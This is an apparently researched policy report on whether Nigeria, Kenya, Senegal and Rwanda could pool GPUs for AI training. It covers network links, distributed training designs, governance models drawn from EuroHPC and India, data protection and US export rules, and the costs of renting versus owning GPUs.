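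Until recently, research traffic between the two regions went through Europe. UbuntuNet's connection to GÉANT ran through London. GÉANT's *WACREN connects six new countries and sets foundation for climate programme* (2025) reports that a new 10 Gbit/s link between Lagos and Cape Town now connects the regional networks directly. Senegal joined WACREN's backbone in the same expansion, launched in October 2025. In principle, data can therefore travel from Dakar through Lagos and Cape Town to Nairobi and Kigali.

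The speed of the rest of that route is unclear. WACREN's early design, published by the Internet Society (2017), had at least 10 Gbit/s in the core and at least 1 Gbit/s on the connections leading off it. Senegal and Nigeria were both candidates for the core, but the network as built may differ. Current speeds for Nairobi and Kigali are harder to find. All the research traffic between the regions also shares the Lagos–Cape Town link. The link exists for uses such as climate data, and GÉANT's *In the field stories* (2026) also mentions water and energy modelling. A training run is therefore unlikely to have exclusive use of the link for two months.

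Commercial links could add capacity. MainOne's *Network Connect* offers connections of up to 10 Gbit/s from Lagos to London and Lisbon over the company's own cable. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells private connections of 10 and 100 Gbit/s from a data centre near Lagos, but they lead into Amazon's network, not to Dakar or Kigali (AWS, 2025).

Even so, the four countries could avoid building any links by exchanging updates through a cloud company. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to storage run by the American company Cloudflare and downloaded the others' from there, without ever connecting to one another directly. If the four countries did the same, a project that aims at digital sovereignty would depend on a foreign company for every exchange.

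Delay matters much less than connection speed. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre. Lagos to Nairobi through Cape Town is about 8,900 kilometres in straight lines, so a round trip takes at least 89 thousandths of a second. Through London it takes at least 118. Real cables are longer, so the true delays may be twice as long. Such delays rule out splitting the calculations of a single layer between countries, which needs delays of a few millionths of a second. But they make almost no difference to an exchange that takes several seconds and happens every few minutes.

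Cable damage is a bigger concern. In March 2024 a break near Abidjan disabled four west coast cables at once, including SAT-3, ACE and MainOne, and repairs took weeks. If that happened during a training run, Lagos and Dakar might still be partly connected through other cables, but those cables would be carrying everyone else's traffic too.

### What the links would carry

The table shows how well four designs would work for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 GPUs at each of four sites and each site processing 1 million tokens per step. The 1 Gbit/s column shows what would happen if the run got a tenth of the Lagos–Cape Town link's capacity. As before, the estimates assume that each update crosses the link once and nothing else goes wrong.

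| Design | Each site sends | How often | Time spent computing at 10 Gbit/s | Time spent computing at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | 16 GB | Every step (1.2 seconds) | 9% | 1% |
| DiLoCo, two bytes per parameter | 16 GB | Every 500 steps (10 minutes) | 98% | 82% |
| DiLoCo with INTELLECT-1's settings | 8 GB | Every 100 steps (2 minutes) | 95% | 65% |
| Streaming DiLoCo, four bits per parameter | 4 GB, in pieces | Every 100 steps (2 minutes) | Nearly all | Nearly all |

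The earlier estimate of 52 days for 400 GPUs assumed that they never wait for data. With ordinary data-parallel training, the run would take about 20 months over a 10 Gbit/s link and about 15 years over a 1 Gbit/s link. INTELLECT-1's settings would cut this to 55 days on the faster link and 80 days on the slower one.

The difference would barely affect Streaming DiLoCo. It needs to send 4 gigabytes every two minutes, an average of 0.27 Gbit/s. A piece containing a tenth of the model would take about 3.2 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s, or fewer than three training steps. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, delays of up to five steps did little harm.

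The countries could also reduce the traffic on the longest stretch, between West and East Africa. Lagos and Dakar could first average their updates with each other, and Nairobi and Kigali could do the same. Only one update would then have to cross between the regions in each direction.

The interconnection Camara describes is therefore technically plausible, even on existing research networks. The most suitable design would probably combine Streaming DiLoCo's small, steady exchanges with a way to continue training when a site is offline. Decoupled DiLoCo does both, but Google tested it on its own chips and with simulated failures, so the four countries would be using it in harsher conditions.

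They could test this there without waiting for 400 GPUs. One server with eight GPUs in each country is enough to hold an 8-billion-parameter model. In about 20 hours of computing, the four servers could continue training an open model with one pass through the 19 billion tokens of African text that Yu and colleagues collected. They would exchange fewer than 50 updates, enough to show whether the links are reliable and whether four teams can keep their machines running at the same time.

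## What would the countries have to agree on?

A trial with one server in each country would need little more than four willing laboratories, but for a permanent pool the countries would have to agree on who pays, who owns the GPUs, who may use them and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Those rules would depend on which of three forms the pool took.

With job sharing, each country keeps its own cluster. With a jointly owned machine, the members pay for one cluster in one of the four countries and divide its computing time. With joint purchase, they place one large order, and each country gets its own GPUs. The table compares the three arrangements for an invented group of members with 1,000 GPUs in total, 400 of them in the largest national cluster.

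| | Job sharing | Jointly owned machine | Joint purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the GPUs | Each member owns its own | All members, or a body they set up | Each member owns its own |
| Largest job at one site | 400 GPUs | 1,000 GPUs | 400 GPUs, for their owner only |
| Members must agree on | How to divide and count time | Location, cost shares, votes and time | Chip, supplier and delivery |
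| If a member leaves | It takes its GPUs with it | It sells or forfeits its share | Little changes |

Camara describes linking GPUs that the countries already have, which fits job sharing best. Joint purchase is the easiest to agree on, because the members owe each other nothing after delivery. Buying together might get them a discount, but 1,000 GPUs would cost about $40 million at the price used earlier, which is a small order for Nvidia. The bigger benefit may be that four identical clusters are easier to share later.

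A jointly owned machine would be the most useful option for large models, since all 1,000 GPUs would be in one place. It is also the hardest to agree on politically, because three governments would be paying for a machine in a fourth country.

### Job sharing, from application to bill

Suppose a researcher in Dakar wants to adapt a speech model to Wolof on a cluster in Lagos. She applies through a shared website, stating how many GPU-hours she needs, why that cluster suits the work and what data she will send. Staff in Lagos check that her software runs on their machines, usually with a short trial. Reviewers from the member countries then judge whether the project deserves computing time and rank it against other applications.

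If they approve it, she gets an account with a budget of GPU-hours. With the kind of federated login that Cape Town plans, she can use her own university's password. She then copies her data to Lagos. Five hundred hours of speech in a common uncompressed format is about 58 gigabytes, which would take about eight minutes to send at 1 Gbit/s.

Next she submits her job to a queue. Scheduling software compares the waiting jobs by the number of GPUs they need, how long they will run, how long they have waited and how much budget their owners have left. A job that needs the whole cluster is hard to schedule because the software has to keep GPUs idle as they come free until it has enough. In the meantime, it can use the idle GPUs for short jobs that will finish in time. Many centres also limit a single run to a day or two, so a long training run is usually a series of shorter ones, each starting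 from the last saved copy.

When the job ends, the software subtracts from her budget all the GPU-hours she reserved, even if a programming mistake left half of the GPUs idle. The site reports the totals every month, and the pool compares each country's use with its contribution.

The countries would have to agree on an exchange rate for time on different machines. If a new GPU trains a model three times as fast as an old one, a country that lends an hour on the new chip should get three hours on the old one in return. The members would have to revise the rate whenever one of them bought new hardware. They could avoid this by awarding time only on a named machine, but would then have no common unit for comparing what each country contributes and uses.

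The members would also have to decide who may apply for computing time. If the pool is open to the whole continent, as Whitehead reports, a university in Ghana might expect access even if Ghana contributed nothing. The members could set aside a fixed share of time, perhaps 5 or 10 percent, for applicants from non-member countries.

### A worked example

Suppose four members contribute clusters of 400, 300, 200 and 100 recent GPUs. This is probably more than the four governments own today. Each member earns time in proportion to its GPUs, so in a 30-day month the largest contributor earns 288,000 GPU-hours and the smallest earns 72,000.

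The smallest member wants to train the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier, which takes 500,000 GPU-hours. The job would take 208 days on its own 100 GPUs. It would take 52 days on the largest member's 400 GPUs, but would use up about seven months of the smallest member's entitlement.

During those 52 days the other three members have 600 GPUs between them instead of their usual 900. If they divide the 600 in proportion to what they contributed, the accounts look like this:

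| Member's own cluster | GPU-hours earned | GPU-hours used | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GPUs | 500,000 | 333,000 | +167,000 |
| 300 GPUs | 375,000 | 250,000 | +125,000 |
| 200 GPUs | 250,000 | 167,000 | +83,000 |
| 100 GPUs | 125,000 | 500,000 | −375,000 |

Job sharing lets a member use its computing hours sooner but doesn't add to the total. The smallest member gets its model five months sooner because the three larger members at first do a third less work than they could have done alone. They get that time back over the next five months or so, while the smallest member leaves its own share to them.

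A member also cannot save up GPU-hours beforehand, because unused hours are lost. It can only lend hours now and trust the others to return them later. The returned hours will be on older GPUs, which matters if clusters lose value as fast as Simmonds estimates.

The example assumes that everyone is short of GPUs. If the members normally keep only 60% of their GPUs busy, all their everyday work fits on the 600 that remain, and the large job displaces none of it. The case for job sharing therefore depends heavily on how much GPU time the members now leave idle, which none of the four governments has published.

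Without cross-site training, no single job can use more GPUs than the largest cluster has. The owner of that cluster would need 52 days to train the same model with or without the pool, and so has the least reason to join. Training across sites on all 1,000 GPUs could cut that to about 21 days.

Two sensible-looking rules would also stop or slow the example job. Capping a member's debt at three months' entitlement, or 216,000 GPU-hours, would rule it out. If each owner could reserve half of its cluster, the job would get 200 GPUs and take 104 days. The members would have to decide whether the pool is mainly for occasional large jobs or for a steady supply of small ones.

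### Who pays for Europe's shared supercomputers

The closest multinational precedent is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with member states and shares the computing time on them. The EU created it in 2018, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets its present rules. The regulation named 29 countries, the EU and two industry associations as members. EuroHPC's programme covers eleven systems in eleven countries, including Leonardo in Bologna, the source of the GPU-hours for African startups.

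EuroHPC is mostly a set of jointly owned machines with a shared application process. The EU's share of the time on each machine is proportional to what it paid:

| Type of machine | The EU pays up to | Owner | EU's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class, at least 10¹⁸ operations a second | 50% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC | Up to 50% |
| Mid-range, at most ten times slower | 35% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC and the host state or states | Up to 35% |
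| Mainly for industry | 35% of purchase cost | EuroHPC, alone or with companies | Up to 35% |

For the first two types, the host country pays the rest of the cost and gets the rest of the computing time. Several countries can also form a hosting consortium and decide among themselves how to divide their share. Lumi, in Finland, is the best-known example. About ten countries paid for it alongside EuroHPC, and each gets time according to its contribution. Lumi is probably the most useful model for the four countries, because most of its owners have accepted that the machine is in another country.

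The regulation also spreads machines among countries. A country that wins one of the larger conventional machines has to wait at least five years before it can bid for the next generation. A similar rule might make it easier for Nigeria to accept a first machine in Kenya, though GPUs age so quickly that five years would be a long wait.

After five years, EuroHPC can transfer a top-class machine to its host, sell it or shut it down. A host that keeps the machine pays EuroHPC for its remaining value. The EU covers EuroHPC's administrative costs, up to €92 million for the whole period, so member states don't argue over staff salaries.

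### Who gets the time

Public-sector users pay nothing for the EU's share of computing time, and neither do companies doing research under certain EU programmes. Small companies can also get free time for their own innovation projects. Commercial users pay market prices and may use no more than a fifth of the EU's share. The EU can demand immediate access in emergencies such as an epidemic.

EuroHPC does not lay down how a country must use its national share, so each user faces two systems, one European and one national. At first an older research partnership, PRACE, ran the European peer review, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Applicants choose between several kinds of access, which the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations sets out in *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025):

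| Kind of access | Node-hours | Length of project | Decision after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, for testing | 200–2,500 | 2–3 months | 2 weeks |
| Development, for improving software | 800–4,500 | 6–12 months | 2 weeks |
| Regular, for research | 20,000–1,800,000 | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme scale | 100,000–3,000,000 | 12 months | 6 months |

A node is one server in the cluster. Leonardo's GPU nodes have four GPUs each, so the 500,000 GPU-hours in the worked example would be 125,000 node-hours, well within the range for regular access.

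Four months is a long wait in AI, and applicants who have just missed a deadline wait even longer. EuroHPC has since added a faster route for AI projects. Slides from EuroHPC JU (2024) describe a simplified review that takes one month and allocates computing time on a first-come, first-served basis, without ranking the projects. But this favours well-prepared applicants, which in Africa would probably be the universities that already have a cluster and staff who know how to use one.

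### Votes, audits and criticism

The EU holds half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board and cannot split them. When the board decides whether to sell or close a particular machine, each state's votes depend on how much it paid towards that machine, and a proposal needs 75% of all votes. The EU can therefore block any important decision.

The four African countries have no member like that. If they paid for a joint machine in proportion to the size of their economies, Nigeria's share would be roughly 60%, Kenya's 29%, Senegal's 8% and Rwanda's 3%. For a $40 million machine, Nigeria would pay $24 million and Rwanda a little over $1 million. Under a 75% rule, Nigeria could block any decision, and Nigeria and Kenya together could always outvote the other two. Equal shares would give each country a quarter of the votes and machine time, but Rwanda would have to pay $10 million. An outside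 funder, such as a development bank, that paid a third or half of the cost could hold the balance of votes as the EU does, but Africans would have less control over the pool.

EuroHPC's hosts must report every January on how users spent their computing time, and an auditor has to check the figures. EuroHPC's own annual report must also show how much time each country used. If the board finds an imbalance, it can shift time between types of user or pay for extra training. These are good rules for a new pool to copy, but it is difficult to say how well they work because comparable public figures on the use of each European machine are hard to find.

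In its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), the European Court of Auditors approved the accounts and payments of EuroHPC and the other undertakings. Across the whole group, it also found weaknesses in management controls, problems with members' contributions, and that the undertakings had dealt with fewer than half of its earlier observations. These findings concern money and management, so they are little help in judging whether researchers get what they need.

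An evaluation study for the European Commission was more positive. It found that EuroHPC had been "particularly effective" in building shared infrastructure and giving Europeans access to it, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission had an interest in a good result because it represents the EU on EuroHPC's board, but EuroHPC's eleven systems support the finding.

Europe's pool has still been too small for very large models. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* acknowledged that even the most advanced European "AI factories" would mainly be able to develop middle-range models. It raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion and provided for much larger "gigafactories", for which the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of their computing equipment.

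Europe's 2026 rules allow a gigafactory with sites in several countries, which is close to what Nigeria seems to want. However, one consortium has to run all the sites as a single technical system, and at least one site must be big enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. The rules therefore exclude a gigafactory made up entirely of small sites, which is the only kind of pool the four countries could form from the machines they have.

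Two other parts of the 2026 regulation would suit them better, and neither requires a new jointly owned machine. One lets member states lend EuroHPC spare time on their machines through a simple administrative arrangement that fixes the amount and the period. The other allows a form of joint purchase, in which EuroHPC negotiates framework contracts for AI chips and each consortium can order from them.

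### India's national pool

India has avoided most of these problems because its pool involves only one government. Private companies own the GPUs, and the state helps users rent them. In March 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at an average of 115 rupees an hour, and that the state would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill (Rajya Sabha, 2025). By early 2026 the pool had more than 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees an hour, according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

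India has found it easier to get so many GPUs than to get people to use them. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users in February 2026, nearly a year after the launch, and only 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs (38%) in use. It suggests that bureaucracy may be to blame. Applicants have to log in with a government identity, prove that they are eligible and submit a draft bill with their subsidy request, which officials then have to approve (IndiaAI lists the steps on its portal). Users have 50 GPUs each on average, so a few large model developers probably account for most of the use.

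Unused GPUs may cost India's government little, because companies own the hardware and the government subsidises only the hours people use. If four governments bought GPUs for a pool, they would bear the whole loss on any that went unused. The Indian approach also fits Abdullahi's view that private companies should pay for the equipment. Nigeria could subsidise time in Lagos data centres for Rwandan and Senegalese researchers without owning any GPUs, provided its taxpayers accepted paying for foreigners' use.

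### Sending personal data abroad

A researcher who copies recordings from a Kenyan clinic to a cluster in Lagos is sending personal data abroad, even if she deletes them the next day. Voices can identify people, and web text is full of names. All four countries have data protection laws, but they set different conditions:

| Country | Law | Main ways to send personal data abroad | Further restriction |
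|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, 2023 | Adequate protection through the recipient's law, a contract or certification; or an exception such as informed consent | The sender must record the legal basis |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Proof of suitable safeguards, or an exception such as necessity for a contract | Sensitive data also needs consent, and some public data must have a copy in Kenya |
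| Rwanda | Law No. 058/2021 | The regulator's authorisation, consent or another listed exception | Storage abroad needs a certificate that permits it |
| Senegal | Law No. 2008-12 | Sufficient protection in the receiving country, after notice to the regulator | Otherwise only small, occasional transfers, or special authorisation |

None of these laws forbids a shared cluster, but a project with speech from all four countries would need four legal checks and could move only as fast as the slowest regulator. Senegal's law is from 2008, and the government has been working on a replacement, so its terms may change. A standard contract approved in advance by all four regulators would remove much of the work.

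The countries could also avoid many data transfers. Each site could clean its own text, remove names and share only the result. Cross-site training would keep even the original text in its home country. Regulators might still object, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. A model trained on Kenyan medical notes could reveal a patient's details in Dakar even if the notes never left Nairobi.

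### The Malabo Convention

African Union members adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. The treaty took effect only in June 2023, after the fifteenth country ratified it. Rwanda and Senegal were among those fifteen, but Nigeria and Kenya were not, and it is unclear whether either has joined since.

The convention restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the African Union unless those countries protect it adequately. It has no such restriction for transfers between members, and all four countries are members. But each country's own law still applies, so the convention does not by itself permit a researcher to send Rwandan data to Nigeria.

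Ratification has a practical effect in Kenya, whose 2021 data protection regulations treat a country that has ratified the convention as having suitable safeguards. That should make it easier to send data from Kenya to Rwanda or Senegal, which have ratified it, than to Nigeria, which has not. Kenya also recognises reciprocal agreements, so it could make one with Nigeria without waiting for Nigeria to ratify. Nigeria and Senegal already share data protection rules from 2010 as members of the West African bloc ECOWAS, but Kenya and Rwanda are outside that bloc.

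### American rules on advanced chips

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that the countries would want, and the United States controls their export. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a list of other countries. It also requires one for buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. None of the four countries was on the list in the department's 2023 rules, so an ordinary Nigerian or Kenyan buyer did not need a licence.

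In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, which would have limited most countries, including these four, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each over about three years. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. It is unclear whether any later rule puts new conditions on African buyers. A pool of 1,000 GPUs would have been far below the Biden rule's limit, so the number of chips is unlikely to be the obstacle.

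Moving and sharing the chips could cause more difficulty, because US export rules continue to apply after the first sale. Shipping GPUs from Nigeria to Kenya would count as a re-export, and Nigeria would have to check the destination and the user again. If a Kenyan logged in to a GPU in Nigeria, the chip wouldn't move, and the US Commerce Department has generally not treated such remote use as an export. But the department warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer headquartered in China was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access much as it controls shipments. It is unclear whether the bill has become law.

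Whoever runs the pool would therefore have to know who its users are and whom they work for. One member's foreign relations could also affect the others. In February 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned a Rwandan minister, James Kabarebe, over the war in eastern Congo. Those sanctions did not prohibit GPU sales to a university in Kigali, but if the US went further, the other three countries might have to cut off Rwandan users or risk losing their own supply.

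Chinese chips would reduce this dependence, but in the same month as its warning about remote use, the Commerce Department said that companies using Huawei's advanced Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules. Ascend and Nvidia chips also need different software, which would make it harder to move jobs between sites.

### Security and misuse

In May 2020 attackers used stolen logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries, and at some sites they installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers often had accounts at more than one centre, so a password stolen at one university could give attackers access to machines elsewhere. A shared login for four countries would create the same risk, but it would also let one administrator block a stolen account at every site at once.

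In Europe, the host of each machine has to keep it secure and protect users' data and trade secrets. EuroHPC is not liable for damage that a host causes in running a machine, and a member's liability for EuroHPC's debts is limited to what it has contributed. When a gigafactory spans several countries, each host is separately responsible for the EU money it receives, and the hosts have to agree in writing how to divide other liabilities.

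The four countries could use a similar division. The host would be responsible for break-ins and lost data at its site, and the university or company that vouched for a user would be responsible for what that user did. Suppose a Kenyan user trained a model on a Nigerian cluster to produce fraudulent messages. Nigeria could close the account and keep the records, but the Kenyan authorities would have to investigate and prosecute. The agreement would need to set a deadline for their response. It would also need to list the uses the pool bans, because the four countries have different laws on political speech. Without a common list, a government could call an opposition group's project "misuse" and ask the other three to delete it.

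The members would also need a way to settle disputes. Under EuroHPC's hosting agreements, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final ruling. The ECOWAS court covers Nigeria and Senegal, and the East African Community's court covers Kenya and Rwanda, but neither covers all four. Arbitration is the most likely solution, and the members would have to agree to it before their first dispute.

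### A member that stops paying or leaves

When a EuroHPC member fails to pay, the executive director sets a deadline. A member that misses it loses its vote until it pays, and the board can expel it. The other members do not have to cover the shortfall. That protects them from open-ended bills but can leave too little money for a machine's electricity, so a small African pool would need a reserve.

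A EuroHPC member can leave with six months' notice but must still honour commitments that EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice. This is fairly easy to enforce with a jointly owned machine, because the GPUs stay in place and the departing member has already paid. Job sharing is riskier. In the worked example, the smallest member owes 375,000 GPU-hours when its training run ends. Over a six-month notice period, its 100 GPUs would provide 432,000, slightly more than it owes. If it left immediately with its finished model, the others would have no machine to seize and little chance of forcing a foreign government to compensate them.

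The largest member could do even more damage by leaving, because it would take 400 of the 1,000 GPUs and end the others' access to large jobs. The members could require a deposit, or let a country borrow only as many hours as its GPUs would earn during its notice period. A six-month notice period would still allow the job in the example, but a three-month one would not.

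## Is pooling better than renting or building alone?

The four governments could avoid most of those negotiations if they rented GPUs from companies or each bought their own. Renting is cheaper for nearly all the African-language work with published GPU figures, and a government with confidential records is better off with a small machine in its own country. A pool makes sense mainly for countries that can keep a shared cluster busy for years.

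### The debate at GITEX Africa

Kashifu Abdullahi, the head of NITDA, made the case for African control at GITEX Africa, a technology fair in Morocco, six months before BUILD 2026. He spoke on a panel whose title contrasted building regionally with staying fragmented. According to TechCabal, he compared the cloud to oxygen and warned that "who owns our data controls us". He wanted African countries to work together, so his argument supports a shared cloud more than a separate Nigerian one.

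Abderrahmane Mounir of Maroc Data Centers said the expense cannot scale if every country builds its own cloud in the name of sovereignty. Adil Al Youssefi, who moderated the panel, agreed that 54 countries could not each build alone, and added that they could not import the solution either. Both men run data centre companies that could win customers from a regional cloud. Nobody on the panel seems to have argued for renting from Amazon or Microsoft.

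Abdullahi modeled the proposal on Gaia-X, a 2020 European initiative to make data services from different companies work together under European standards. Common standards would help Africans move data between clouds, but Gaia-X doesn't run a shared computer, so EuroHPC is a closer precedent for pooling GPUs.

Al Youssefi called Cassava's cluster a "drop in the ocean", and that is even truer of the few hundred GPUs that the four governments may control. This is a reason for caution, but he was judging the cluster against Africa's share of the world's population, which is a poor guide to how many GPUs a country needs. The need depends on the work its people want to do, and so far most of that work has fitted on one server.

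### The cost of a useful hour

Mounir's argument about cost is easy to test with a formula:

cost per useful GPU-hour = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + hourly running cost) ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the share of available GPU-hours that does useful work. Suppose a GPU and its share of a server cost $40,000 and last four years, or 35,040 hours. The purchase comes to $1.14 an hour. If electricity, cooling and staff add $0.40 an hour, the total is $1.54. Each useful hour then costs $5.14 if the GPU is busy 30% of the time, or $1.93 if it is busy 80% of the time.

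The purchase price is still about right. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists the card alone at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, which leaves about $10,000 for the server and network.

The running cost looks too low for Nigeria, where electricity alone would cost 70 to 83 cents per GPU-hour if a site generated all its own power. TechCabal reports that operators spend 20–30% of their cost each year on electricity, cooling and staff. If "cost" here means the purchase price, the middle of that range is $10,000 a year, or $1.14 per GPU-hour, which raises the total to $2.28.

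| Utilisation | Running cost of $0.40 an hour | Running cost of $1.14 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5.14 | $7.61 |
| 38%, as in India's pool | $4.06 | $6.01 |
| 60% | $2.57 | $3.81 |
| 80% | $1.93 | $2.85 |

Pooling can save money by raising utilisation. If four countries each have 100 GPUs that are busy 30% of the time, they use an average of 120 of their 400 GPUs. A shared cluster of 150 could do the same work at 80% utilisation, for $6 million instead of $16 million. Members would have to accept some queues when they all needed the cluster at once.

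The partners could only make that saving before buying GPUs, and Nigeria proposes to connect GPUs they already own. To keep those GPUs busy, the four countries would also need users with work ready to run, and India's experience suggests that such users are harder to find than chips.

### What renting costs

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives providers' list prices, which vary about sixfold for the same family of chip. The table adds a price for one-year contracts from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, based on a survey of over 100 buyers and sellers, and a price for Udutech's hub in Lagos.

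| Provider and terms | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Africa GPU Hub, Lagos (chip unknown) | Under $1 |
| Runpod, on other people's machines | $1.99 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 |
| Lambda, one server with eight GPUs | $3.99 |
| Nebius | $4.50 |
| Lambda, cluster for two weeks to a year | $5.54–6.16 |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 |
| Google, on demand | $11.06 |
| Microsoft, on demand | $12.29 |

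On-demand customers pay only for the hours they reserve, so the provider bears the cost of idle GPUs. Owning a GPU is cheaper than renting one from Lambda at $3.99 if it is busy more than 39% of the time, assuming the low running cost, or 57% assuming the high one. A pool that matched India's 38% utilisation would cost at least as much as renting.

Under a one-year contract, the customer pays for idle hours, just as an owner does, so utilisation doesn't affect the comparison. The owner's cost of $1.54 to $2.28 an hour can be compared directly with the contract price of $2.35. However, the formula leaves out interest. At 10% a year on half the purchase price, which is roughly the average debt over the GPU's life, interest adds 23 cents an hour and raises the higher estimate above the contract price. Owning in Nigeria could easily cost as much as a contract abroad, while owning next to cheap,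 reliable power should cost less.

The Lagos price of under $1 an hour is less than an H100 costs its owner, even in constant use. Udutech may be using older chips, or somebody may be subsidising the service. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.06 an hour for the oldest group of chips in November 2026, which fits the first explanation. Such chips are fine for teaching and small experiments, but they do much less work per hour than an H100.

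Cassava may have little computing power left to rent out. Its Cape Town site is already full, according to *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Cassava is trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs. That could buy as many as 25,000 at $40,000 each, though some of the money would go on networks and the funding talks may fail. MTN also plans AI-ready sites in Nigeria and South Africa with an investor from the United Arab Emirates. If either plan succeeds, African renters will have far more GPUs available to them than the pool could offer.

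### Does buying age badly?

The obvious objection to buying is that AI keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question.

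Costs fall fastest for the newest abilities. The cost of reaching a given score drops about 75-fold a year at first, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, a government with a fixed job, such as translating an archive, could save most of the cost by waiting a year.

Other measurements show slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared about 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a given quality of AI roughly halved in a year. But the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate many more tokens while they reason. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

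An owned GPU does not become obsolete nearly that fast. Most of the fall in price seems to come from better models, since Roodman and Bye found that the price of computing itself has fallen far more slowly. An owner can run a better open model on the same GPU and get part of the gain for free. But owners can't run the best closed models on their own GPUs, so a renter who pays per answer still gains more.

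Rental prices are a better guide to how GPUs age. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of an H100-hour at $6.62 in late 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025, a drop of 58%. The price then barely moved, and was $2.80 in March 2026. One-year contract prices rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and several providers raised their list prices between August and October 2026. Some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

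Simmonds's estimate that a cluster loses most of its value in 18 months therefore looks too pessimistic for the present market. SemiAnalysis arranges GPU rentals and sells data about them, so it has a reason to describe a busy market, but the providers' own price lists are consistent with its account. A buyer should still allow for another fall like that of 2023–25. If a GPU is worth using for two years instead of four, its hourly cost rises from $1.93 to $3.35, assuming 80% utilisation and the low running cost.

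A general-purpose model becomes outdated much faster than the chip it was trained on. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for one consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less. If the four countries spent two months training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, it would soon compete with free models that run on a gaming computer. The Hausa and Wolof text they collected would stay useful, because developers could train every later model on it.

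### Reasons to own GPUs anyway

Falling prices for AI that solves mathematics problems in English don't guarantee good answers in Wolof. John Palfrey of the MacArthur Foundation asked the BUILD 2026 audience to preserve lesser-spoken African languages. For AI to work well in these languages, someone has to collect text and train models. A rented GPU trains a Wolof model as well as an owned one, so language coverage is a reason to pay for training, but not necessarily to buy chips.

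Confidential data is a better reason not to rent. A health ministry may not want patient records on a foreign company's machine, because a foreign court might order the company to hand them over. But a shared cluster in Lagos would also be abroad for a Kenyan ministry. A small cluster at home is therefore better for confidentiality than a pool, unless the pool uses cross-site training and each country's records stay where they are.

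Renting from abroad also carries a currency risk, because the bills come in dollars every month. If the naira lost half its value, a Nigerian university's rental bill would double in naira, while the cost of running a GPU it had already paid for would rise only through fuel and spare parts. The last devaluation made computing less affordable in Nigeria, according to GSMA, and limits on foreign exchange restrict access to cloud services in countries such as Ethiopia. Buying with a dollar loan would carry the same risk. A local provider that charges in naira would spare its customers from having to find dollars each month, although it would probably raise its prices after a devaluation.

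Staff also gain skills by running a cluster. Engineers who rent computing power learn to train models, but they learn less about cooling, networks and failed GPUs. They could learn much of this from one server in each country, for about $320,000. Technicians in Dakar would learn little from a shared cluster in Nairobi unless they could spend time there.

Renters can lose access to computing power even without a hostile government. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s, because half of the providers it asked had none left. Buyers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Wars can also interrupt supply, and Popa notes that data centres in the Gulf became targets in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran. A country that owned its chips would have kept working through all of this, but would still depend on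 Nvidia and American export rules for the next generation of chips. A member of a pool would also depend on three other governments.

### Who gets the value

Melanie Hui warned in Abuja that whoever controls the infrastructure could capture more of the value, EconoTimes reports. Owning GPUs would only partly help. In the two cost estimates above, the purchase price is half to three quarters of the cost of an owned GPU-hour, and nearly all of it goes to Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. Owning therefore keeps a quarter to a half of the spending at home, minus any imported fuel, while renting abroad sends out the whole payment.

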